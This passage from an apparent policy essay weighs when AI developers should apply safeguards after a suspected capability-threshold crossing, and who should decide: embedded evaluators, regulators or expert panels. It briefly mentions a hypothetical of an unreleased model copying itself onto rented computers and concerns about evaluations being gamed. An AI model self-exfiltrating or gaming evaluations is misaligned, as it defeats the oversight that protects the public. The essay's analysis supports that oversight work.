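A developer that acts on a suspicion protects its own models, but it can't protect the world from anyone else's. If competitors release equally capable models without safeguards, its own safeguards prevent only a fraction a of the loss, and the rule becomes

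p > C/(C + aL)

Suppose the loss from not adding filters to a model that has crossed the threshold is 19 times the cost of adding them to one that hasn't (L = 19C). If filters would prevent the whole loss, the developer should add them once the probability of a crossing reaches 5%. If they would prevent only a tenth of it (a = 10%), that probability should be about 34%. A pause would require an even higher probability, because it costs far more than filters and may prevent very little of the loss.

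The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026. Favaro and Clark, writing for the company, said that a pause by one developer would mostly change who was in the lead. They said a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for when it starts and ends. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October the company indicated it would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

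Anthropic benefits from this argument, which excuses it from the most expensive measures. But the calculation is the same for a developer with no selfish motive. The fraction a can change, because each developer's safeguards prevent more of the total harm as more of the leading developers adopt them. OpenAI activated its biological safeguards two months after Anthropic did. Its own framework required it to act, and there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic's example.

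Precaution is a weak argument for persuading others, because they may disagree about the probability that the threshold has been crossed, the cost of safeguards, or the harm from failing to act. A competitor could accept a 10% chance of a crossing and still refuse to act, because safeguards would cost it more or because it expects less harm. Better evidence can settle only the disagreement about probability. To act together despite the other disagreements, developers would have to agree in advance on the probability at which they would all act.

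Two triggers therefore make sense. A developer can protect its own models when there is a low probability that they have crossed the threshold. Measures that everyone has to take together can wait for a higher probability, confirmed by outsiders. The drawback is that these joint measures come later, perhaps much later, so the developer's own protections have to be good enough until then.

### Who should make the finding

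The decision rule depends on the probability of a crossing and the ratio of L to C. The probability is a matter of fact, which someone with good access to the model can estimate. The ratio is partly a matter of values, and even a completely honest developer has a conflict of interest in judging it, because the developer bears nearly all of C while most of L falls on other people. If the developer would bear 5% of the loss (a = 5% in the formula above), its own interests favor acting once the probability of a crossing reaches 51%, while the public would want it to act at a probability of 5%.

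In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also saw conflicts of interest as a serious problem, since companies may understate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

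Most respondents wanted companies to announce publicly when they exceeded a threshold, but there was no agreement on what companies should do next. The survey is a limited guide to 2026 because only 116 people finished it, it took place before either precautionary activation, and it included no question about whether thresholds were a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have suggested to participants that thresholds were desirable.

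#### Embedded evaluators

The developer has the best evidence and can act fastest, so the most promising change is to let outsiders see the same evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI began doing this in 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (October) describes Anthropic's terms, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November) describes OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
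| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

The METR staff are in a weaker position than the bank examiners Anthropic compares them to, whom regulators station inside large banks. METR depends on an agreement with the company rather than on legal authority. The arrangement is still an improvement on METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report early in the year, which Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

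METR's assessment of accelerated research shows how such access works in practice. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and did so extensively. But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Without that right, readers could not tell whether the evidence for a conclusion was weak or just secret.

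*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a four-level scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which was the best practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which the paper recommends as the next goal for leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the top two levels. After a 2025 review for Anthropic, METR warned that its own methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them.

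Many of the people behind the proposal work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in more audits. Their rules for independence would bind those organizations too. Auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. These rules would have covered the METR team member who declined a job offer from Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a redacted version. At least one body outside the company could then check whether the redacted evidence supported a finding about a threshold.

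#### A regulator

Unlike an evaluator, a regulator could require a developer to act. It could also decide how to weigh a false alarm against a miss on behalf of the people who would bear the loss. But governments have mostly chosen thresholds that are easier to measure than capability. Even the framework for a law that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later, as training dangerous models becomes cheaper.

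Computing power is a reasonable way to decide whom to regulate, since anyone with the company's records can calculate it. But it can't show that a model is dangerous, and the experts in the 2024 survey widely agreed that it should not be the only basis for judging whether one is.

Governments can also act without determining whether a threshold has been crossed. In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz describes how the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, with almost no warning. Officials cited a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that they had learned about from Amazon. Anthropic's chief executive had told them he saw no need for a shutdown. The episode shows that a government can act within days. It also shows why developers may want a regulator to commit to a definition and a standard of evidence beforehand. Otherwise, they can't predict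 what will count as a crossing or how to end the restrictions.

#### An expert panel

An independent panel could avoid both the developer's conflict of interest and a government's politics. The closest plan to this concerned money rather than safety. Under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to some of OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

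In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement so that the payments run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. This removed the panel's main purpose before it had verified anything. The companies had billions of dollars at stake and good reason to want a clear answer, but they found it easier to agree on a date than on a judgment about capability.

Safety commitments can't copy that solution, because a dangerous ability may arrive long before or after any chosen date. A panel could still settle disputes between a developer and its evaluators if it had a written definition, access to the confidential evidence and a deadline of days or weeks. The international scientific panels have none of these for individual models.

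In what is probably the best arrangement, the developer and embedded evaluators would independently estimate the probability that the threshold had been crossed. A regulator would set in advance the probability that would trigger each measure. The developer would apply a measure as soon as either estimate exceeded its trigger level. If the developer disagreed, it could then ask a panel to lift the measure, which would stay in place during the dispute. The regulator would need access to the unredacted evidence, which neither company's published terms provide.

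### Preparing without a declared crossing

Any system of triggers can stall while people argue about whether the condition has been met. In experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups usually contributed enough money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe when they knew exactly where the threshold was, but almost always failed when they knew only a range for it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, think disputes about AI thresholds could block action in a similar way. They recommend that governments work out what they would need to be able to do, whichever crisis comes first.

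In one of their examples, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, a government can ask today who would notice, which agency would be in charge and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud provider shut the model down. Britain's experience with pandemics shows the danger of planning around one forecast. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country's plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

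Mengesha and colleagues consider four kinds of crisis: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. They vary three features of each crisis, such as whether someone caused it deliberately, to get eight scenarios. They then rate possible government responses by whether they would apply, whether the government could use them in time, how well they would work, and what harm they might do to others.

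In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, most of the responses would not have been available in time without preparation. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities, so governments could start on both before they agree on how likely each danger is. The evidence for the ranking is thin, because the team assessed only 13 of 65 responses and no more than two people rated each one. The team presents the pilot as a demonstration of the method.

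Preparation cannot replace thresholds entirely. A government can write a plan and pass a law without declaring that a threshold has been crossed, but it still needs grounds for shutting down a particular company's model. Mengesha and colleagues themselves see some value in if-then commitments and want governments to revisit their plans when conditions reach agreed signposts.

Building safeguards in advance does make the decision easier. In the earlier example, the warning had to come at an 11-hour time horizon because safeguards took three months to build. If they were already ready, the delay would fall from 6.5 months to 3.5, and a warning at 20 hours would be early enough. Evaluators could then gather evidence for nearly one more doubling of the time horizon before anyone had to decide.
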